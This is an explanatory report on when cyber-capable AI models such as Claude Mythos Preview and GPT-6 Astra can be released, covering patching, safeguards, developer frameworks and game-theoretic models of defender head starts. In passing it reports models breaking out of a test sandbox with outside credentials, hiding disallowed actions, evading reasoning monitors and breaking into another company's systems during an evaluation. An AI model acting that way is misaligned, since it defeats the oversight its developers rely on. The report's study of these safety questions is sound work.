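# When a dangerous AI model can be released: patching, defensive parity and wider evaluation

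## The release decision and the terms it uses

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a large language model, and in the same announcement declined to put it on general release, which would have let anyone sign up and use it. Under the plan in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model would go to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They would use it defensively, to find and fix flaws in their own code and in widely used open-source code before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

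Anthropic did not present the restriction as permanent. Its stated goal was to let users "safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale", meaning models at least as capable as Mythos Preview. Somebody therefore has to decide what must be true before such a model can be released to everyone, and what evidence would show it.

The case for holding the model back rested on what Anthropic's staff had seen in testing. They had used it to find thousands of serious vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, were more worried that the model could turn a vulnerability into an exploit (working code that uses the flaw to do something unauthorised) and join several such pieces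 into a complete attack. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, gave the model's predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, several hundred attempts at exploiting flaws it had found in the Firefox browser, and it succeeded twice. When they reran the experiment with Mythos Preview, they got 181 working exploits. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had one by morning, so the ability did not depend on an expert user.

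No written rule required the decision. Anthropic stated in the model's system card, which reports its safety testing, that the choice did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, so the policy is a poor guide to when the restriction should end. "Held back" is also slightly too strong for this model. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's frontier red team, said in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) that the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available.

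OpenAI set a loose precedent in 2019 when it withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 over fears of disinformation and spam, then published it in stages. In *Claude Mythos* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) points out that OpenAI acted from general caution about an unknown, whereas Anthropic was responding to a specific danger.

Some people doubted that Mythos Preview was unusually dangerous. The security firm AISLE gave small, freely downloadable models the pieces of code that contained several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, and the models spotted much of what was wrong. But AISLE already knew where to look, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*. Searching millions of lines of code and proving that a flaw is usable takes most of the effort. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports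 a stronger objection from sceptics, who noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. To the extent that they are right, the restriction kept less from attackers than it seemed to, and defenders outside Glasswing also lost less by not having access.

### How a flaw becomes a patch or an attack

Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically for security work. Carlini and colleagues attribute its skill to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and say that the gains that help it repair flaws also help it exploit them. The skills overlap because writing a patch, a software change that removes a vulnerability, starts with the same two steps as an attack. Defenders and attackers both have to find the flaw and then show that it is real, usually by making the program crash on demand. A defender's request to find and demonstrate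 a bug therefore looks much like an attacker's.

After that the paths separate, and the defender's is longer. In Anthropic's version it runs as follows:

1. Copies of the model each read a different file, guess where a flaw might be, and run the program to test the guess.
2. Another copy judges whether each reported flaw is real and worth attention. Human specialists then check the most severe ones.
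3. Anthropic tells the software's maintainer privately and publishes the details later, an arrangement called coordinated disclosure. Its limit is 90 days plus a further 45.
4. The maintainer writes a patch and tests that it removes the flaw without breaking anything else.
5. The maintainer ships the patch in an update.
6. Users install it. A patch protects only the machines that have it, and the share of affected machines that do is the patch coverage.

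Most of the delay comes after vulnerabilities are found. When Anthropic announced the model, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found. By June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) identified verifying, disclosing and patching as the bottleneck.

An attacker who finds an unknown flaw (a zero-day) has to build an exploit, pick targets, reach them and avoid detection. The attacker doesn't have to wait for anyone else to do this, and one unprotected machine may be enough. Attackers can also start from a defender's patch. Once the patch is public, they can compare the old and new versions of the software, see what changed, and work back to the flaw. Such a flaw is called an N-day, meaning that it is publicly known but still open on every machine without the update.

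Working backwards from a patch to an exploit used to be slow. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft had published the relevant fix. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested how far models shorten the job. Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches and finished the first in just under an hour. The fixes in that test had been visible in Mozilla's public code for a median of 19 days before the release that carried them to users. Firefox is a favourable case for defenders because it updates itself. On Windows, Microsoft's managed update service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of enrolled devices and forces a restart only on day 11. The experiment ran only against Firefox's JavaScript engine, and it did not cover finding targets, delivering the exploit or evading detection, all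 of which take a real attacker time.

Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes the idea behind Glasswing as giving defenders a head start, a period in which they can use a model and attackers cannot. If the second route is now this quick, the head start has to last until defenders have installed the fixes. If a fix ships the day before general release, attackers who have just acquired the model can use the fix to work out how to attack the many machines that don't have it yet. Hospitals and factories would be the most exposed, because they often have to wait for a fixed maintenance window to update their equipment.

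Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to have the advantage eventually. They draw a comparison with fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to see what breaks. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard part of defence. The analogy is reasonable for the long run, but it doesn't show how long defenders would take to gain the advantage. Carlini and colleagues also concede that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if developers release models carelessly.

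### Forms of release

Developers choose among several ways to release a model, which differ in who can use it and how much the developer can undo. Public argument tends to treat release as a yes-or-no decision.

| Form of release | Who can use the model | What the developer can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff | All access, unless someone steals the model |
| Restricted access | People or organisations the developer has vetted | Access, but not flaws already found or exploits already built |
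| Outputs only | Customers who submit code and receive findings, without directing the model themselves | Access, but not findings already delivered |
| General release with safeguards | Anyone who signs up, with dangerous requests blocked | Access; the developer can also tighten the safeguards |
| General release without safeguards | Anyone who signs up | Access, but not whatever users did in the meantime |
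| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware, who can also alter the model | Nothing |

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Once a developer publishes them, others hold copies that it cannot reach, and users can train the safeguards away. Every other form of release keeps the weights on machines that the developer controls or rents, so it can switch access off. Access has been withdrawn before. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the US government imposed restrictions on two of Anthropic's later models in June 2026 and lifted them for one after Anthropic added protections. But withdrawing access does not remove exploits that users have already saved, or answers that a rival has collected to train its own model, a practice known as distillation.

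One model can also take several of these forms at once, in which case there is no single answer to whether it has been released. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes how this worked in November 2026 for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks high-risk security requests and passes them to a weaker model. Mythos is for vetted users, but business customers without that vetting can still have Mythos 5.2 scan their code through a product called Claude Security.

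Estimates of how much the choice matters are guesswork. *Claude Mythos #2* (thezvi, 2026) quotes some from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. He thought that publishing Mythos Preview's weights in the spring would have caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, with a substantial chance of around a trillion, and that general release with hastily built safeguards would have caused tens of billions. Greenblatt called these views low-confidence and noted that he is no cyber expert, so the totals deserve little weight. The roughly tenfold gap between the two forms of release is more useful.

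Boaz Barak of OpenAI disagreed with Anthropic. He argued that keeping a model for internal use is itself risky, and that a developer learns much more by releasing it, even in a version that refuses too many security requests. Mowshowitz replied that defenders first need time to secure at least the major software. Two months later, Anthropic did roughly what Barak had suggested by putting Claude Fable 5 on general release with safeguards, as the South China Morning Post reported in *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026).

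### What people say must come first

Mowshowitz wanted important software patched before release, and Barak wanted safeguards that work. These are two of the five conditions people in this debate have proposed, often without distinguishing them. A developer could meet any one of them while failing the rest.

**The important flaws are patched.** The evidence for this would be records of which flaws a model found, which of them maintainers fixed, and how many machines have the fix. A patch count is of little use without that last figure. It is also unclear whether the work ever finishes. Mowshowitz considers the possibility that code is secure once a strong enough model has checked it, but he thinks it more likely that each stronger model will find flaws the last one missed. There is a little evidence for his view from Firefox. In a comment quoted by Help Net Security, Mozilla engineer Brian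 Grinstead says that each round of hardening with Claude has left fewer and subtler bugs, and yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1.

**Defenders keep pace with attackers.** This condition, often called defensive parity, holds when defenders find vulnerabilities, fix them and deploy the fixes at least as fast as attackers with comparable models find and exploit them. There is no agreed measure of it. Because parity depends on relative speed, defenders could patch many vulnerabilities and still fall behind if attackers were speeding up more. In *Anthropic Mythos*, the entrepreneur Steve Blank (2026) proposes measuring it with exercises in which one team attacks a system and another defends it, and by timing how long each organisation takes to put a change into operation after identifying the need for it.

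**The safeguards hold.** Safeguards are measures to stop a released model from helping with harm, such as refusal training, account checks, monitoring, and classifiers (smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones). Anthropic named this as the condition for wider release. On 2 June it wrote that, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built robust enough safeguards, and it released Fable 5 about a week later. The evidence comes from people looking for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. Failed attempts can raise confidence but can't prove that no jailbreak exists. This condition is of almost no use for models with open weights. If a model's safeguards did hold, patch coverage would matter much less for that model. It would still matter for other companies' models, since Anthropic expected many companies to have Mythos-class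 models within 6 to 12 months and thought they might release them without safeguards.

**The model stays within its instructions.** Safeguards against misuse don't prevent a model from exceeding its instructions while working for a well-meaning user. In its April system card, Anthropic reported rare cases of its models taking clearly disallowed actions and, more rarely still, seeming to hide them. It has since run more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), where most of the tasks were impossible without breaking out. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. That is a large improvement, but suspicions of being tested also appeared more often in the 5.2 models' output than in that of any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic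 accepts that this makes their behavior outside a test harder to predict.

**People beyond the first group have checked.** This condition is about who verifies the evidence for all the others. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that the most striking thing about the episode was how much it relied on the judgement of a few private actors who are not accountable to the public. Some open-source developers went further and wanted Mythos Preview released so that every defender could use it, which would allow outside scrutiny but give up the head start. Anthropic did give the model to outside testers, including government organisations, before the announcement. It also published cryptographic fingerprints of flaws that it could not yet describe. When the full reports come out, anyone can confirm that Anthropic held them in April, but until then outsiders have to take its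 word for how serious the flaws are.

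## What developers say must be true before release

Developers have published release conditions in standing frameworks, written before a dangerous model exists, and in announcements about particular models. OpenAI used its framework to decide whether to release GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview for reasons outside its framework, so its conditions for releasing that model come from its announcements. Both companies made release depend on safeguards but not on any level of patching, even though patching was the reason Anthropic gave for the head start.

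### The standing frameworks

Under the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025), OpenAI tests new frontier models for a few dangerous abilities, including cyberattack, that could cause "severe harm". It defines this as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The framework has two capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which OpenAI must add protections.

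| Cyber threshold | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole cyber operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Secure the model; have safeguards against misuse before external release, and against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
| Critical | Find and exploit zero-days of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal | Have sufficient safeguards during development too; "halt further development" until it has specified what a Critical standard of protection is |

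OpenAI can release a model at either level once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Its staff can argue that malicious users can't get the dangerous ability out of the model, that monitors will catch those users before they do too much damage, or that everyone with access is trustworthy. They are supposed to choose a measure and a pass mark for each safeguard, but the framework contains no pass marks. ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, complains that without a stated level of assurance the document "isn't much of a commitment". That seems right for release decisions, because an outsider who knew every test result still couldn't work out from the framework whether a model qualified.

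OpenAI makes the release decision internally. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides, and may do so without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Outside experts may give opinions but have no vote. It is also disputed who does the underlying work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, which OpenAI denies.

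OpenAI has a High threshold partly because it worries that a model at that level could upset the balance between attack and defence, but nobody has to measure that balance before a release. At the High level, OpenAI commits to contributing to better defensive tools and policies, but doesn't state what they must achieve. The framework covers patching only for OpenAI's own systems and for jailbreaks, where one suggested measure is how long it takes to close a newly discovered one. Better defences could still matter indirectly, because the thresholds refer to well-protected targets. If those targets became much harder to attack, the same model might no longer reach Critical.

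As part of the test, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers how much risk other companies' models already create. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. The framework has no similar clause for relaxing requirements after a successful patching campaign.

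Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a similar structure. The September 2025 version requires a safety case before the external launch of a model that reaches a "critical capability level". A safety case is a detailed argument, with evidence, that the developer has reduced the risks to a manageable level. The company reviews its own safety cases.

Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy, whose third version took effect in February 2026. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview against the policy, but said it withheld the model because of its "large increase in capabilities".

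### Anthropic's condition for Mythos-class models

Before releasing a Mythos-class model to the public, Anthropic stated its condition for release three times, each time in more demanding terms. In the announcement of 7 April, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, the company wrote that it needed to "make progress" on safeguards that detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new safeguards first on an upcoming Claude Opus model, where a failure would matter less. Willison, who had no access to Mythos Preview, thought giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

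By 22 May, Anthropic no longer treated progress as enough for release. It wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models, and promised general release "once we've developed the far stronger safeguards we need". According to the same update, open-source maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic estimated it had reported to them. Anthropic gave several reasons for the low number, including that many reports were recent, but it did not say how many fixes would be enough for release.

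On 2 June Anthropic said it needed "highly robust safeguards" before release. It said these were difficult to build because they had to stop attackers without blocking defenders, who make similar requests. It had not yet developed them, and in the meantime it added about 150 organisations to Glasswing.

A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, the model automatically passes risky requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, told Axios that the company had first run internal safety tests and that staff and outsiders had attacked the safeguards. She said Anthropic was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, so some legitimate security and scientific work would also go to the weaker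 model.

Anthropic went from having no adequate safeguards to having them in a week. It presumably didn't build them in that time, since the testing Penn described takes a while. A plausible explanation is that it gave up some precision, because a developer that accepts blocking many harmless requests can block more harmful ones with the same classifier. This is an inference from the two statements, and Anthropic may have just finished its tests that week. None of the earlier statements included a figure for how robust the safeguards had to be, so outsiders couldn't check whether Anthropic had met its condition or lowered it.

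The texts therefore support the reading that patching was the reason for the head start and safeguards were the condition for release. The distinction is especially clear in the May update, where Anthropic withholds technical details about the flaws until patches are "widely deployed" but attaches no such condition to the model's release.

This may be consistent, because patching also protects against competitors' models, which Anthropic can't put safeguards on. In May, Anthropic gave the prospect of such a model as its reason for starting Glasswing. On this view, the deadline for the head start depends much more on competitors than on Anthropic's own release date.

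The argument works only if Anthropic's safeguards hold, though. If someone gets past them, every unpatched flaw is exposed to Anthropic's model as well, and patch coverage becomes the second line of defence. That was a reason to set a target, such as the share of reported critical flaws that maintainers had fixed. But volunteers did much of the work, and some had already asked Anthropic to slow its reports because they needed more time to write patches. A fixed target would have made the release date depend on people Anthropic couldn't direct, who had other things to do.

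### How OpenAI applied its criteria to Astra

OpenAI began acting on its written threshold in August, before it was sure that Astra had crossed it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, concluded that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI moved Astra into more isolated test environments, restricted its network access, strengthened the encryption of its weights, and set up automated monitors to read its written reasoning and interrupt risky actions. Internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new controls had to stop.

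Separately, in July, agents running on other OpenAI models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, which added to the pressure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, describes the changes that followed. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. If a monitor now raises an alarm about a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work being monitored.

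OpenAI made the designation on 1 September. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build exploits from known vulnerabilities. Astra might have seen those vulnerabilities in training, so OpenAI made a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In assessments led by human experts, it built an attack that escaped from a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's account to full control. These results are close to the framework's first definition of Critical, although the word "many" in that definition's reference to systems leaves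 room for judgement.

OpenAI then had to show that it had covered two dangers: malicious users, and harmful actions by the model that nobody had authorised. To guard against malicious users, it trained Astra to refuse more, made it more cautious with accounts that look risky, and kept classifiers and later investigation as further layers. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether that is enough depends on how much the other layers catch, and the framework has no figure for all the layers combined. For unauthorised actions, OpenAI relied on alignment training and on monitors that can stop a task.

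OpenAI also said Astra would be broadly available, but that only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work at first. Others would get that access later through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders. The exploit results above came from the version with Daybreak Blue access. OpenAI could therefore put a Critical model on general release while restricting the ability that made it Critical, much as Anthropic had done with Fable and Mythos.

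When Astra launched on 3 September, OpenAI disclosed a weakness in one of these protections. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, and that it sometimes evaded the internal monitors when testers instructed it to. OpenAI said the model had done this mainly under instruction and broke safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. Six days later, the company added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

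It is unclear whether OpenAI followed its own framework, which required it to halt development until it had specified a Critical standard. OpenAI stopped much of its work on Astra but let training and evaluations continue where they met the new controls. It had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but the update was still only planned in mid-August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* links to the April 2025 version, in which the detailed security requirements are for High models. A charitable reading is that the controls announced in August and September were the missing standard, published in instalments. Even so, OpenAI was writing the standard while applying it, and it judged its own compliance.

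The company disclosed no role for patching in its decision to release the model. Two days before the launch, it was still reporting the two new V8 flaws to V8's maintainers.

OpenAI's later proposals still concentrate on the developer's control over the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, requires a model to pass one safety review before internal use and another before external release. The company also introduced safety cases, and cited its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of taking more time. In December, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that every developer should prove its safeguards are adequate before a model exceeds an agreed capability limit. They suggested that the criteria for passing the first limit focus on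 whether people can monitor the model, and left open who would enforce the limits. They favoured setting the limits using perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) alongside other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories.

### Who gets to defend themselves

A week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI objected to the principle behind it. According to an AFP report in The Standard, the company did not think it practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It preferred to verify users by more automated and objective means and admit as many legitimate defenders as possible. Its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, covered thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

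Anthropic's own estimate of the need supports OpenAI. On 2 June it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing had about 200 members at the time. However competent and honest they are, people whose software isn't on the list have to wait.

Anthropic can mainly reply that the number of members understates the number of people protected. It estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people each. When such a partner fixes its code, every user who installs the update benefits without needing access to the model. This is a good argument for starting with the makers of widely used software, but their fixes do much less for an organisation whose weak point is a program it wrote itself or a badly configured network.

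OpenAI also restricted access, offering GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse fewer security requests, only to the "highest tiers" of its programme. Even an automated check applies criteria that someone at OpenAI chose, and verifying a person's identity doesn't reveal what they will do with an exploit. The disagreement was about how many people to admit, and whether to admit them by rule or by invitation. That disagreement narrowed further in September, when OpenAI initially limited Astra's advanced functions to a small group of testers.

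Boaz Barak avoided much of this argument by proposing to restrict what Mythos would do instead of who could use it. He suggested a general release, even if the model refused too much. Mythos could refuse cyber tasks or pass them to a weaker model, as OpenAI had done with its coding agent Codex. People outside the company would then know what the model could do. Fable 5 has a similar design, which shows that the proposal was workable by June.

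Barak's proposal may still not have been workable in April. It was conditional on Anthropic trusting its safeguards, and in May Anthropic was still saying that nobody had good enough ones. Refusing too much also helps only when the system flags a request as risky. An attacker can present a search for flaws as ordinary debugging, or find a jailbreak. Anthropic's plan to refine its safeguards on a weaker Opus model would have revealed some of what Barak wanted to learn, at less risk, but not how people would attack a stronger model.

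In this dispute, only Zvi Mowshowitz made patching itself the condition for release. He held that at least the major software had to be reasonably secure first. This condition is attractive because a machine patched against a flaw stays protected from it whichever company's model the attacker uses, and whether or not anyone's safeguards hold.

But he didn't define "major" or "reasonably", so a model could be held back indefinitely. Delay also hurts defenders who are waiting for access, although they can still use public models. In its May update, Anthropic reported that business customers had used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, largely because they were fixing their own code and didn't have to go through volunteers. Whether another month of restriction is worthwhile depends on how many machines defenders can patch in that month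 and how soon attackers will have a comparable model anyway.

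## Mathematical models of a head start for defenders

How long a head start should last depends on how fast defenders patch and how soon attackers catch up. Two papers from July 2026 model this trade-off mathematically. Both build on an older question in economics about how long the finder of a flaw should keep it secret.

### Why disclosure has a deadline

In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008), a planner acting in the public interest sets a protected period during which a software flaw stays secret, and the vendor then chooses when to release a patch. Without this period, attackers would learn of the flaw before a patch existed. But vendors in the model already tend to patch later than is best for society, and an endless period would give them little reason to hurry. The best length is therefore somewhere in between, and the planner shortens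 the period to make the vendor patch sooner. Extra time doesn't guarantee a better patch. The industry norm became 90 days, sometimes with a 30-day extension.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions under which this arrangement protects users. Attackers must not already know of the flaw. The vendor must patch it before somebody else rediscovers it. And once the patch is public, users must have time to install it before attackers can work out an exploit from it.

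Capable models weaken the first two conditions by making flaws easier to discover. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, cite an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year, which works out to roughly a 1.4% chance over a 90-day deadline. At those odds, a vendor could patch slowly with little risk. Rediscovery is presumably much more likely if an attacker can run a similar model on the same code, because similar models will tend to find similar flaws.

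Mythos Preview quickly turned new Firefox patches into exploits, which is a warning about the third condition, but records of real attacks are harder to interpret. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reproduces data from the Zero Day Clock, a public tracker of the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first exploitation. For the median flaw exploited in 2025, that time was zero days. The figure excludes flaws that were never exploited, and the exact zero is partly rounding, because the data record whole days. It is also more relevant to the first condition than the third, because an attacker who strikes before disclosure already knows of the flaw and doesn't need a patch to work from. Lbath and colleagues examined a decade of public records and found no noticeable change by 2026 in the time from disclosure to attack or from report to fix, even though the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more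 than doubled that year. So far, the evidence that the third condition is failing comes mainly from tests.

Landolt and colleagues start from a model in Canann's *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2019), which adds a hacker who weighs the cost of searching for flaws and users who decide whether an update is worth installing. In that model, publishing a flaw can be the best policy only when zero-days are cheap to find, because the hacker will then attack whether or not anyone publishes. Landolt and colleagues consider the limiting case, in which AI makes searching almost free. Attackers then find flaws regardless of when anyone discloses them, so the timing of disclosure stops protecting users, and defenders have a head start only while they have a better AI model than attackers do.

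### The Oracle's Gambit: a race on each flaw

Landolt and colleagues set up a game in which the decision moves from the finder of a flaw to the laboratory that builds the model. The laboratory moves first and commits to a release schedule, anticipating how a defender and an attacker will respond. Economists call this a Stackelberg game. The laboratory has three options. A public release gives both sides the new model at once. A pre-release gives it to the defender immediately and to the attacker after some number of rounds. An embargo leaves both sides with the previous model.

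The defender and the attacker then race on each flaw for 48 rounds of about a week each. In every round, each side may attempt one step on one flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, and can then use the exploit in every remaining round. Once the defender ships a patch, the attacker can also work back from the patch straight to an exploit.

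Shipping always succeeds. The other steps succeed with a probability that depends on which model the player has. These are the rates for the last two models that Landolt and colleagues considered:

| Step | Who takes it | Chance per round with Claude Opus 4.6 | Chance per round with Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Both | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Exploit writing | Attacker | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Working back from a patch | Attacker | 0.17 | 0.29 |
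| Patch writing | Defender | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Patch testing | Defender | 0.29 | 0.37 |

An exploit does one unit of damage per round while no system has the patch. After the defender ships the patch, the share of systems covered is min(1, ρ × rounds since shipping), where ρ is the share of systems that install it each round. The exploit's damage falls by the share covered. If ρ is 0.1, half the systems are covered five rounds after shipping, so the exploit does half a unit of damage per round. After ten rounds, all systems are covered and it does none.

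Landolt and colleagues solve the race by working backwards from the last round, finding each side's best move given everything that could follow. The laboratory then picks the schedule that gives it the highest payoff. This payoff is the defender's welfare minus a penalty for every round that the laboratory keeps the model from the attacker. The defender's welfare is the negative of the expected damage, minus a small penalty for each action.

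Their main result is that the gap in capability between the two sides protects the defender, while the level they share does not. A rough version needs only arithmetic. A step with success probability p takes 1/p rounds on average, so at Mythos Preview's rates the attacker needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 rounds, to have an exploit. The defender needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37, plus a round for shipping, or about 10.2. The same sums for the three schedules give:

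| Schedule | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender ships a patch after |
|---|---|---|
| Embargo (both have Opus 4.6) | 11.7 rounds | 13.2 rounds |
| Public release (both have Mythos Preview) | 7.1 rounds | 10.2 rounds |
| Pre-release, while the window is open | 11.7 rounds | 10.2 rounds |

Public release makes both sides faster, but it increases the attacker's lead from 1.5 rounds to 3.1. The defender finishes first on average only in a pre-release.

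The full solution, with two flaws, follows the same pattern. When both sides moved from GPT-4o's rates to Mythos Preview's, attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's welfare rose only slightly, from −13.79 to −13.22 (closer to zero is better). Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, in which both sides improve but neither gets ahead. When only the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker stayed at Opus 4.6's rates, welfare rose to −9.47 and attack frequency fell to 0.26.

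The defender's longer route, to which they attribute the attacker's advantage, explains only part of it on their own numbers. At GPT-4o's rates, the defender still finishes sooner on average, in 34.7 rounds against the attacker's 39.3. The attacker moved ahead because, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the rate for exploit writing rose more than sixfold, while the rates for patch writing and testing rose only a little over threefold. Likewise, if exploit writing had improved only by the same proportion as patch writing from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the attacker's lead would have stayed at about 1.5 rounds. The case for a head start is therefore strongest for a model that has improved more at attack than at defence, and defenders would need less of one for a future model with the opposite balance.

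For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best window with two flaws was 24 rounds, or about 168 days. It improved welfare by 3.48 over public release, which is most of what the defender would gain if the attacker never caught up. Landolt and colleagues set the delay penalty at 0.05 per round, so the laboratory's penalty for this window is 1.2, and pre-release still does much better than public release. An embargo carries a penalty of 2.4 over the 48 rounds and gives the defender no lead over the attacker, so it ranks below the 24-round window.

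With a single flaw, the best window was half as long. For that version, Landolt and colleagues also drew new values for the uncertain rates 150 times for each of four successive upgrades. A pre-release of some length was the best choice in 80% to 95% of draws. The median window was 25 rounds for the upgrade from GPT-4o to OpenAI's o4-mini, 19 from o4-mini to Claude Opus 4.5, 11 for the small step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and 12 from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

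Anthropic waited about nine weeks between announcing Mythos Preview and releasing Fable 5, less than either of the windows for that step. That doesn't mean it released Fable 5 too early, because the game leaves out safeguards, which Fable 5 had, and assumes that a public release gives the attacker everything the model can do.

### What patching speed changes

The value of a head start depends heavily on ρ. The next table follows one flaw and assumes that attackers, once they have a working exploit, use it in every round. In the third column, they have the exploit in the round when the patch ships. In the last column, they get it five rounds later.

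| Time to full coverage | ρ | Total damage, exploit ready at shipping | Total damage, exploit ready five rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 rounds | 0.05 | 10.5 | 6.0 |
| 10 rounds | 0.1 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 rounds | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 2 rounds | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

For the slowest systems, doubling the speed of installation cuts the damage from 10.5 to 5.5, a slightly larger reduction than delaying the attacker by five weeks. Where patches spread within five rounds, a five-week delay removes the damage entirely, and a longer one has no further benefit for that flaw. But a laboratory has to choose one delay for everybody, so a release date that leaves plenty of time for a self-updating browser may be far too early for hospital equipment.

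Fast patching also blocks the attacker's second source of exploits, reverse-engineering patches. Landolt and colleagues varied ρ, which controls how fast patch coverage grows, in a scenario with two flaws. When coverage grew slowly, up to 54% of the attacker's exploits came from reverse-engineering patches. That share fell to zero once ρ passed about 0.45, which corresponds to full coverage in a little over two weeks.

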